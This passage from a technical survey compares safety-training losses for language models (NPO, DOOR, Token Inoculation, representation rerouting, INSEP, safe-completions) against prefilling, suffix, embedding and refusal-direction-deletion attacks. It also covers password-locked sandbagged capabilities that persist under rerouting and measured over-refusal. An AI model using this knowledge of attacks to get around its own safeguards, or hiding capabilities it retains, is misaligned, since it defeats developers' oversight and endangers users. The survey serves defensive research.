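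Negative preference optimization (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a benchmark with invented biographies of 200 authors. A Llama-2-7B-Chat model first learned all the biographies and then had to forget some. Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about the forgotten authors from those of a model that never saw them. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO-based methods passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Giving the retain loss more weight also improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of a normal answer while NPO removed the facts.

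TOFU differs from safety training in two ways. The model learned the biographies in one short round of fine-tuning, whereas knowledge of how to do harm is spread through its pre-training data. And the ideal result on TOFU is a fluent answer with the wrong facts, which is not what a developer wants when a user requests dangerous instructions.

NPO also inherits DPO's problem with long answers, since $W$ depends on the probability of the whole answer. At $\beta=0.5$, $W$ is close to zero once each token in a 300-token answer has become 3% less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, this happens once each has become 15% less likely. According to *Simplicity Prevails*, a later paper on unlearning, comparing with the reference model also spreads the training effort unevenly over easy and hard examples, and gives no useful smoothing early on, when $W$ is close to 1 for every example. The paper's proposed replacement,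 SimNPO, doesn't use a reference model.

### The DOOR loss

Zhao and colleagues combine NPO with recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. They call the result DOOR, for dual-objective optimization for refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta).$$

The first term trains the model on what to write after a harmful prefix. The second applies to every token of the harmful answer, given the harmful tokens before it. The objective also includes a retain loss on harmless data, with its own weight.

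Each term in DOOR's loss makes up for something the other lacks. NPO alone lowers the probability of a stored harmful answer but doesn't determine what replaces it, which could be another harmful answer, a wrong one or nonsense. A recovery example specifies the replacement but trains the switch to it at only one position at a time. In DPO, a single weight slows learning on both halves of the loss. DOOR keeps that weight on the harmful answer, where it prevents collapse, and removes it from the refusal, so the model keeps learning the refusal at full strength even after the harmful answer has become very unlikely.

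The gradient analysis supports this design only in part. It treats a response as one item and leaves out the harmful prefix, so it compares the losses as if every refusal began at the first token. It therefore gives a reason to expect an SFT term to teach ordinary refusals faster than DPO does. It does not predict how far into a harmful answer the model will still recover, which depends on the prefixes in the data and on how the model's shared weights generalise from them.

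### Weighting the tokens of a refusal

A variant called W-DOOR gives each token of the refusal its own weight:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(r_t\mid x,h_{\le k},r_{<t}).$$

The weights come from a reward for individual tokens and are meant to emphasise those that matter most for refusing, such as "Sorry". One natural reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability under a safety-trained model and its probability under the reference model, which is DPO's implicit reward applied to one token at a time. Tokens that safety training has made much more likely then get more weight than tokens any fluent model would have written.

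Weighting tokens can matter because a long refusal has many unimportant words, and without weighting, much of the training goes into reproducing one particular phrasing. Suppose a 50-token refusal has a first token with a probability near zero after the harmful prefix, and the other 49 tokens have a probability of 0.5 each because several wordings would work. The push on the first token is about 1 and the pushes on the rest add up to 24.5, so the first token gets about 4% of the total. If it is given ten times the weight, it gets 29%.

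Decoupled refusal training strengthens the same signal by including more points where the response switches to refusal, whereas W-DOOR keeps one switch per example and gives it more weight in the loss.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Zhao and colleagues compared these losses with DPO, with recovery examples alone, and with representation rerouting, which changes the model's activations on harmful text. The table gives the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B.

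| Training | Prefilling attack success |
|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% |
| DPO | 21.0% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% |

The recovery examples account for 47.6 of the 51.3 percentage points by which W-DOOR improves on the original model. Adding NPO contributes another 1.6 points, and weighting the tokens contributes 2.1. Together, these last two steps halve the number of attacks that still succeed after the recovery examples are added. But a developer with time for only one change should choose the recovery examples.

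Suppression may still work well without recovery examples, which leave it less to do when the two are combined. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model without disturbances or recovery examples, and it still resisted most prefills, probably because its loss suppressed harmful tokens. The two terms may have largely the same effect on short prefixes, in which case NPO would help more against attacks that do not resemble the recovery examples.

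A developer who tested only prefills would have discarded representation rerouting. It was the weakest of the trained models on prefills, which are close to what recovery examples and DOOR train for. But it did best on attacks less like that training, both multi-turn attacks, which lead up to a harmful request over several messages, and suffix attacks, which add a string found by search to the request.

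Prefilling results are therefore a poor measure of general robustness. They show whether a model can recover once its answer already contains harmful text. Multi-turn and suffix attacks act earlier, by changing how the model interprets the request, and a model can resist these attacks well but prefilling badly, or the reverse. Fail-closed training produced the same split on Llama-3-8B, which is hard to reconcile with robustness being a single quantity.

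The multi-turn comparison used only 94 dialogues for Llama, however, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Zhao and colleagues also built the attacks using the model as it was before the extra training. An attacker who searched for weaknesses in the trained models might succeed more often, and a different model might prove most resistant.

Zhao and colleagues also report that robustness correlates with how far training shifts the model's token probabilities and with how the model represents refusal and harmful tokens internally. These correlations cannot show that a larger shift makes a model safer, since any effective training has to change the probabilities somewhere.

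### What the XSTest rate counts

Zhao and colleagues check for over-refusal by reporting a refusal rate on XSTest. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as 350 safe requests. The unsafe prompts are safe prompts changed slightly to make them harmful. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Every XSTest rate in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 450, while neither 250 nor 350 fits all the rates as a total, so the rates appear to include the unsafe prompts.

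If the refusal rate covers both safe and unsafe prompts, a lower rate is not always better. A perfect model would refuse only the 200 unsafe prompts, for a rate of 44.4%. A model that refused 180 unsafe prompts and 20 safe ones would have the same rate, as would, in principle, one that refused 200 safe prompts and answered every unsafe one. A rate above 44.4% means that the model refused some safe prompts, and a rate below it means that the model answered some unsafe ones. When two models have similar rates, readers cannot tell from the rates which model is more useful. They could tell from separate rates for safe and unsafe prompts, which would require no new experiment.

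Representation rerouting had a further advantage here because its retain data included XSTest prompts, so its rate partly measures how well it learned its training data.

### The case against suppression

NPO and DOOR are based on the assumption that making harmful text less likely makes a model safer. Lee, Han and Yun dispute this in *Mark, Don't Erase* (July 2026) for subjects such as virology, where the same facts are useful for both vaccine research and weapons. They argue that training a model to suppress dangerous answers also damages related harmless knowledge, and that a model that cannot recognize a dangerous answer cannot refuse selectively.

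Their alternative, Token Inoculation, trains the model to predict the hazardous answers, but only after a special marker token:

1. A program scores each sentence in a collection of biology papers for hazard and puts the marker in front of those above a threshold, about 40% of the sentences.
2. The model continues its pre-training on this text.
3. In fine-tuning, it learns to give the hazardous answer to 2,000 questions when the marker comes directly before the answer. On 500 of the same questions without the marker, it learns to refuse.

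For a hazardous question $x$ with answer $h$ and marker $m$, the fine-tuning loss contains

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x,m).$$

The second term raises the probability of the harmful answer, whereas NPO would lower it. The training code never sets the marker as a target, so the model does not learn to produce it. The company running the model leaves the marker out of normal conversations.

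Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. The original model got 79.2% right and scored 79.7% on a set of general and biological knowledge questions. After Token Inoculation, the two figures were 17.9% and 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut hazardous accuracy further, to 1.9%, but lowered the general score to 47.9%. NPO did worse than Token Inoculation on both, at 44.8% and 50.3%. According to the abstract, hazardous accuracy stays near 18% across models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but it was 26.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's general score also fell, from 71.9% to 56.2%.

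The open-ended version of the test is more informative because it shows what a model does when it fails to answer correctly. Three language models judged whether each response contained usable hazardous detail, and the fourth column gives the share of responses that at least one of them flagged. RMU is an unlearning method that works on the activations.

| Training | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
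|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

NPO had much the same effect as it had on TOFU. The model answered 97.5% of the hazardous questions incorrectly and refused none. But a wrong answer can still describe real procedures or materials, and 16.9% of its responses contained usable detail, rising to 39.4% on the 142 most dangerous questions. The model had also lost most of its knowledge of ordinary virology.

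This is strong evidence against using NPO alone. It is weaker evidence against DOOR, which combines NPO with training on refusals, because the comparison includes no method that does both. Token Inoculation did not do best on every measure. Ordinary refusal training left the least usable detail, half as much as Token Inoculation. Token Inoculation also refused 30% of harmless virology questions, while the original model refused none of them.

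To test whether knowing the harmful answers makes refusal more selective, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge separated dangerous from harmless questions better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). Wrong training answers could also confuse a model in ways unrelated to how much it knows about the hazard.

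The method also faces a criticism made of inoculation prompting, the broader technique in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that it does not appear without the request. Riché and Warncke, whose 2026 analysis Lee and colleagues discuss, found that irrelevant patterns in the training text reproduce a substantial part of the effect. The model may associate the behaviour with whatever accompanied it, in which case rewording the prompt usually weakens the protection. Lee and colleagues respond with a control in which the marker appears only in fine-tuning and so has no meaning from pre-training. On their combined score for safety and usefulness, which runs from 0 to 1, this version got 0.70 and the full method got 0.83. Marking the pre-training text clearly helps, but the method achieves most of its score without it, so the criticism still partly applies.

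The more basic objection is that the model still has the dangerous knowledge. When the software put the marker at the start of the answer, in effect a one-token prefilling attack, Qwen2.5-14B got 80.4% of the hazardous questions right, slightly more than before training. Users of a hosted model cannot carry out this attack, because typing the marker into a question did not work and even made refusals a little more common. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights from their claims, though any of them could insert the marker. They also did not test prefixes of ordinary harmful text, so we don't know whether a few sentences of a hazardous answer would have the same effect.

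## Losses on internal representations

All the losses described so far depend on the probabilities of output words, even in latent adversarial training and fail-closed training, which disturb the model's activations while it learns. A loss can also apply to the activations themselves, without using target words. The developer runs the original model and the model in training on the same text, compares their activations at each token, and penalises some kinds of difference or similarity.

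In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful text. There are countless attacks and wordings of a harmful answer, but they argue that these states do not depend on which attack was used. Disrupting them should therefore also work against attacks that nobody anticipated during training. Chua and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal returns once a model is writing a harmful answer partly supports this argument.

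### The rerouting loss

Zou and colleagues' loss, representation rerouting, turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Let $a_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model's activations at some token and layer, and $a_\theta$ those of the model in training. The loss on harmful text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\cos(a_\theta,a_{\text{ref}})\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

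If the original activations are $(1,0)$ and training rotates them to $(0.8,0.6)$, the loss is 0.8. The loss is zero at $(0,1)$, which is at a right angle to the original, and the maximum in the formula keeps it at zero if the vector turns further.

On harmless text, a retain loss keeps the activations where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\|a_\theta-a_{\text{ref}}\|_2.$$

The balance between the two changes during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

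$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with $\alpha=10$ and 150 steps, the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rises from 0 to 5. Training therefore disrupts the harmful states first, then repairs the damage to ordinary text. The two losses can still differ in influence when their weights are equal at the end, because the cosine in the rerouting loss never exceeds 1, while the distance in the retain loss has no upper limit.

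Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They trained only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, which took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The loss covers every token of the harmful request and answer, so the 200th token of the answer gets a training signal just as the first does. It uses no harm score and doesn't depend on how predictable the next word is, so the reasons given by Young and by Lyu and colleagues for weak learning at later tokens don't apply to it.

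The cosine loss does not specify the direction in which the activations turn, and giving them a target direction worked less well. On Llama-3, training that pulled the activations towards a constant random vector failed to converge. Training that pulled them towards a new random vector with positive entries at each step converged, but the average attack success rate over six attacks was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

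### Choosing harmful and harmless text

For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers, and discarded any that closely resembled HarmBench's. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest questions.

Llama-3 already refused harmful requests, so its training needed two additions. One was a set of harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. A harmful request can put a model that has learned to refuse into a refusing state, and the training would then reroute activations tied to refusing rather than to producing harmful answers. Zou and colleagues found that leaving out the requests lowered average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%.

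The retain set also includes refusals, so that the model still refuses a plain harmful request in the normal way. Leaving refusals out reduced attack success further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. In the finished model, refusal is the first defense, and rerouting takes over if an attack gets past it.

### Broken text instead of a refusal

Rerouting only trains the model away from certain activations. Unlike a recovery example, it doesn't specify what the model should write after a harmful prefix, and the later layers have never learned to turn the new activations into sensible text. Under attack, the model typically starts the harmful answer, then produces meaningless text before reaching the harmful details.

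The change can begin before the model writes anything. When Zou and colleagues prefilled the response with an explicit harmful opening, the activations of both Llama-3 and Mistral-7B changed direction sharply within the prefix. When they disguised the key word in Mistral's prefix, the change began only after the model started writing.

Gibberish withholds the dangerous information as well as a refusal does, but it gives the user no explanation, and a false positive turns a harmless answer into gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggest that a company running the model could detect the unusual activations, stop the output and show a refusal message instead. They also mention steering the activations towards a refusal direction or the token that ends the answer, but leave this for later work.

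Broken text also makes results harder to measure. A harm classifier will usually label gibberish safe, and a search for refusal phrases will miss it. In their over-refusal test, Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase or was improbable enough to suggest that the model had broken down.

### The original results

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests before and after rerouting. The embedding attack adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the input, and the adjusted vectors don't have to correspond to real words. The activation attack pushes the model's internal state away from refusal.

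| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Embedding | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Activation | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

The training data contained none of these attacks. With Mistral, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2, which trains against GCG. That is slightly better than rerouting, but prefilling still succeeded against R2D2 46.9% of the time. Rerouting's prefilling result is impressive for a loss with no refusal target after a harmful prefix. However, the prefixes were single generic sentences promising to help, and Zou and colleagues note that more specific ones can be more effective. Zhao and colleagues later found that prefilling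 succeeded much more often against rerouting on Llama-3.

The method also worked for a model that calls software functions. Developers can force such a model to begin its answer with a function's name, which has much the same effect as prefilling. When forced this way, Llama-3 carried out 82% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14% afterwards. Its score on an ordinary function-calling test did not fall.

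General ability hardly changed. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral, while R2D2 scored 6.00. HellaSwag scores fell by about two points for both models. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

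Zou and colleagues also tested monitoring for harm, using classifiers trained on the same data to read the activations at each token and stop the answer if they detected harm. The classifiers and rerouting had about the same refusal rate on WildChat. Over five attack settings on Llama, average attack success was 9.0% with a linear classifier, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with rerouting. The comparison favours the classifiers in one way, because no attack tried to evade them. Better classifier design might close the gap, and Any-Depth Alignment later achieved very low attack success with a linear probe placed at a different token.

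### Later re-tests

Outside researchers found more unnecessary refusals and weaker protection than the original tests had suggested. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) found that refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4% to 38.5%. This is compatible with the WildChat figures, because few ordinary conversations come as close to harmful requests as OR-Bench's prompts do. But some of the added robustness may come from the model reacting to anything that resembles harm, which is much easier to train than recognising harm more accurately.

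The same short investigation found the rerouted model moderately vulnerable when an automated search aimed for a different kind of opening, and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by the model's activations. Stronger versions of the embedding attack also break it. The original paper called embedding attacks "an unrealistically strong threat model" for language models. That is fair for a hosted model, whose users can only send text, but not for one with downloadable weights, since anyone running it can feed in whatever vectors they like.

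Results also vary by model. The November 2026 paper *INSEP* trained eight models with rerouting at its published settings and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. After prefilling, average harm fell from 0.339 to 0.161. On Qwen2.5-7B, rerouting had almost no effect, with harm of 0.098 compared with 0.101 for the original model. On Mistral-7B, it reduced average harm to 0.011, but 38% of the model's responses were incoherent. Searching for better settings considerably improved rerouting's overall score on Qwen, so its weak result there was probably due to settings tuned for other models. A developer would need to repeat that search for each new model and check the quality of the text as well as its harmfulness.

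### Whether the capability is gone

Zou and colleagues describe rerouting as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. But training may only have blocked access to harmful knowledge that is still in the weights. In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King tested this possibility in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, using models that hide an ability behind a password.

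Le and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then added rerouting for prompts without the password. When the password was present, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the capability was "gated, not destroyed".

The paper also reports that removing the rerouting adapter restored the earlier model. This is weaker evidence, because removing an adapter always restores the original weights. The password result shows only that rerouting can leave a capability intact when training protects another way to reach it, which safety training normally doesn't do.

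The block was still hard to bypass. In a model without rerouting, Le and colleagues recovered 99% of the accuracy gap between the locked and unlocked states by setting activations along one direction to the value they take when the password is present. On the rerouted model, the same edit slightly lowered accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. A more flexible edit also recovered nothing, even though it reproduced the unlocked activations almost perfectly along the direction that mattered. They attribute this to the adapter acting again in later layers on every pass through the network, which undoes a fixed edit made earlier.

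Scoring only the chosen answer letter can easily mislead. On a second rerouted model, released by another team, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap by this measure. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit recovered 35% of the gap in coherent answers.

*INSEP* provides evidence from ordinary harmful requests that knowledge can survive rerouting. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, a rerouted Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.705, nearly the same as the undefended model's 0.727. Such a short run probably didn't teach the model all that knowledge from scratch, which suggests that rerouting had only blocked it. Le and colleagues' results also indicate that the knowledge can survive, but fine-tuning worked much less well for them. Their models, tasks and training differed, so the two results don't settle how durable the block is.

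### How losses on words change refusal inside a model

Losses on output words also change activations, though the developer doesn't control how. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared three such losses, starting from the base versions of three open models. The first two were SFT on safe answers and SFT on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds to the SFT loss a term that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

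Attack success was measured on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, most of them disguised, and on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
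| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT had the highest over-refusal on every model and was the weakest or nearly the weakest against attacks, so refusing more harmless questions doesn't guarantee more safety. ORPO resisted attacks best but still refused about a third of the harmless questions. Its advantage may come partly from the data, because it needed paired answers and therefore used a different set of prompts. Reasoning reduced over-refusal most on Gemma and Qwen, though Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, which could miss some refusals that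 follow a chain of reasoning.

To find out how each model refused, the study compared the model's activations on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. It then copied the activations of individual components from one run into another and measured the effect on refusal. The study calls the components with the largest effect the refusal circuit.

In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced similar refusal directions, while training with reasoning produced a different one. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but after training with reasoning, it grew gradually through the network. Training a model to explain its decision therefore seems to change how it reaches that decision, as well as its first words.

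The individual components varied more between models. In Llama after SFT, one attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several components. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal evenly, which Nguyen and colleagues link to its high over-refusal. But Llama refused even more harmless questions after SFT, when a single head dominated its circuit, so spreading refusal evenly can't be the general cause.

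All the attacks changed the request, so the comparison doesn't show which circuit would keep working after a harmful prefix. Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, no loss of ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. They conclude that none of the three losses achieved all of these.

### Making the refusal signal hard to separate

Fail-closed training prepares a model for attackers who delete its refusal direction. Attackers usually find that direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. *INSEP* instead trains the two groups of activations to overlap along that direction, so the subtraction no longer yields anything useful.

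Let $p$ be the position of a request's activations along the estimated direction, measured at the request's last token. The separability of harmful requests $U$ and harmless requests $S$ is

$$d=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_U[p]+\operatorname{Var}_S[p]}.$$

If the two averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1, $d$ is 8. If training brings the averages to within 0.2 of each other and the variances stay the same, $d$ falls to 0.02. Shrinking all the activations would not lower $d$, since the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

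Overlap alone would be easy to achieve by destroying refusal altogether, so the full loss has three more terms:

$$\lambda_d\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)}+\lambda_r\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}+\lambda_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefill}}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the starting parameters. The refusal and compliance terms are SFT losses on the original model's own correct refusals and helpful answers. The prefill term is a recovery loss on affirmative openings. *INSEP* also has an adversarial step, which searches 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests for the 64 of each that are easiest to separate, then applies the separability term to those.

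After training, the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, the estimated refusal direction separated the two groups almost perfectly before training and no better than chance afterwards. A different direction, chosen to separate the groups as well as possible, still did so almost perfectly. Deleting that direction did not disable refusal (the harm score was only 0.036), so the trained model evidently refuses by some means that neither direction captures.

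An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B shows what each term contributes. The table gives harm scores from 0 to 1 under two attacks, and the share of coherent responses.

| Training | Prefilling | Deleting the direction | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.101 | 0.801 | 99.0% |
| Full loss | 0.022 | 0.052 | 100.0% |
| No prefill term | 0.062 | 0.270 | 99.6% |
| No separability term | 0.010 | 0.381 | 99.6% |
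| No compliance term | 0.010 | 0.030 | 58.7% |

The separability term did not reduce harm from prefilling attacks, which was slightly lower without it. Most of the protection against these attacks came from the prefill term, a loss on output words. The prefill term also helped substantially against deletion of the refusal direction, perhaps because learning to refuse after an affirmative opening gives the model a way to refuse that depends less on its state at the end of the request. The model trained without the compliance term had the lowest harm score, but over 40% of its responses were incoherent.

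Across the eight models, average harm over five attacks was 0.083 with *INSEP*, 0.308 with rerouting and 0.499 with no defence. The comparison somewhat favours *INSEP*, because four of the attacks delete or edit refusal directions, which it was designed to resist. Latent adversarial training had lower average harm on prefilling (0.003, compared with 0.036 for *INSEP*), but it made Llama-3.2-1B refuse 86% of harmless test prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, *INSEP* raised over-refusal only from 5.1% to 6.4% and left the MMLU score unchanged.

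The prefilling test used short affirmative openings, so it doesn't show whether the model would recover after hundreds of harmful tokens. The protection against deletion also depends on which tokens the attacker uses to estimate the direction. Standard *INSEP* training covers only the request's last token. When attackers could also use the four tokens before it, the worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.328. Training on all five positions reduced it to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

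## Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Most of the methods described so far treat a refusal as the safe response to a harmful request. Output-centred training instead scores an answer on whether its content is safe and useful. A refusal can still score well, but a careful partial answer may score better.

OpenAI introduced its version, called safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method and compare it with refusal training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They focus mainly on dual-use requests, where the information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained with refusals, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. o3 gave full calculations when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused outright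 when the same request was reworded to sound slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the numbers even when given the first wording, but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

### How safe-completions work

Safe-completions build on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3. In that method, a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The supervised stage has four steps:

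1. Add the relevant policy to a request, with an instruction to consult it.
2. Have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer.
3. Have another model, which also has the policy, filter out unsafe answers.
4. Fine-tune on the original request without the policy, using the reasoning and answer as the target.

In step 2 of deliberative alignment, the model had to either comply or refuse. With safe-completions, it can fully answer a harmless request, give general guidance without operational detail on a restricted topic, or refuse with a brief reason and suggest alternatives.

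The reinforcement learning stage then scores the answers that the model samples. One reward model gives each answer a safety score $s$ and another a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Severe or definite violations of the policy get $s=0$, and milder ones get an intermediate score. An answer can get a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives.

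These invented scores are for a dual-use request:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Full [harmful instructions] | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the full instructions would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so the reward would only slightly favor the refusal. Multiplying the scores instead gives the full instructions a reward of zero. The gibberish that rerouting can produce also gets almost zero, because it is unhelpful.

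Grading violations by severity helps when all of the model's samples break the policy. If every violation scored zero, the last two answers in the table would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Graded scores train it to favor the milder violation.

However, grading also lets the model trade safety for helpfulness. Adding the extra detail raises $h$ from 0.7 to 0.8, which increases the reward if $s$ stays above 0.875. OpenAI's short announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* calls safety a constraint, but the product $h \cdot s$ enforces that constraint strictly only if the safety score drops steeply at the policy's limit.

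OpenAI changed the policy as well as the reward. The old rule for illegal activity required the model to refuse anything that looked like a request for instructions. The new rule is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. But if a user states a clear wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

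### Tests against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illegal activity, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers for safety and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table shows how the results changed with safe-completions.

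| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Over 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method itself. In that comparison, safety improved mostly on dual-use requests, as the design would suggest. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, although the additional failures were probably mild. The large helpfulness gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scale, which gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety education and 3 for useful alternatives. A model could therefore gain a point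 or two just by learning to add such material to its refusals.

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these requests, and the safe-completion model's helpfulness was about half a point higher. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful, which is what the graded reward is meant to achieve. But the supervised stage also teaches the model to leave out operational detail, and the experiment changed both stages at once, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

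Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grades. They compared answers to 2,000 requests on topics related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

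### Safe-completions in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

In 2025, OpenAI described safe-completions as a feature of every GPT-5 model. A year later, the term appears mainly as a heading and a measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the safety policy. A bare refusal would presumably count, so the rate alone doesn't measure helpfulness. The card reports over-refusal separately and finds that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October, keep the heading.

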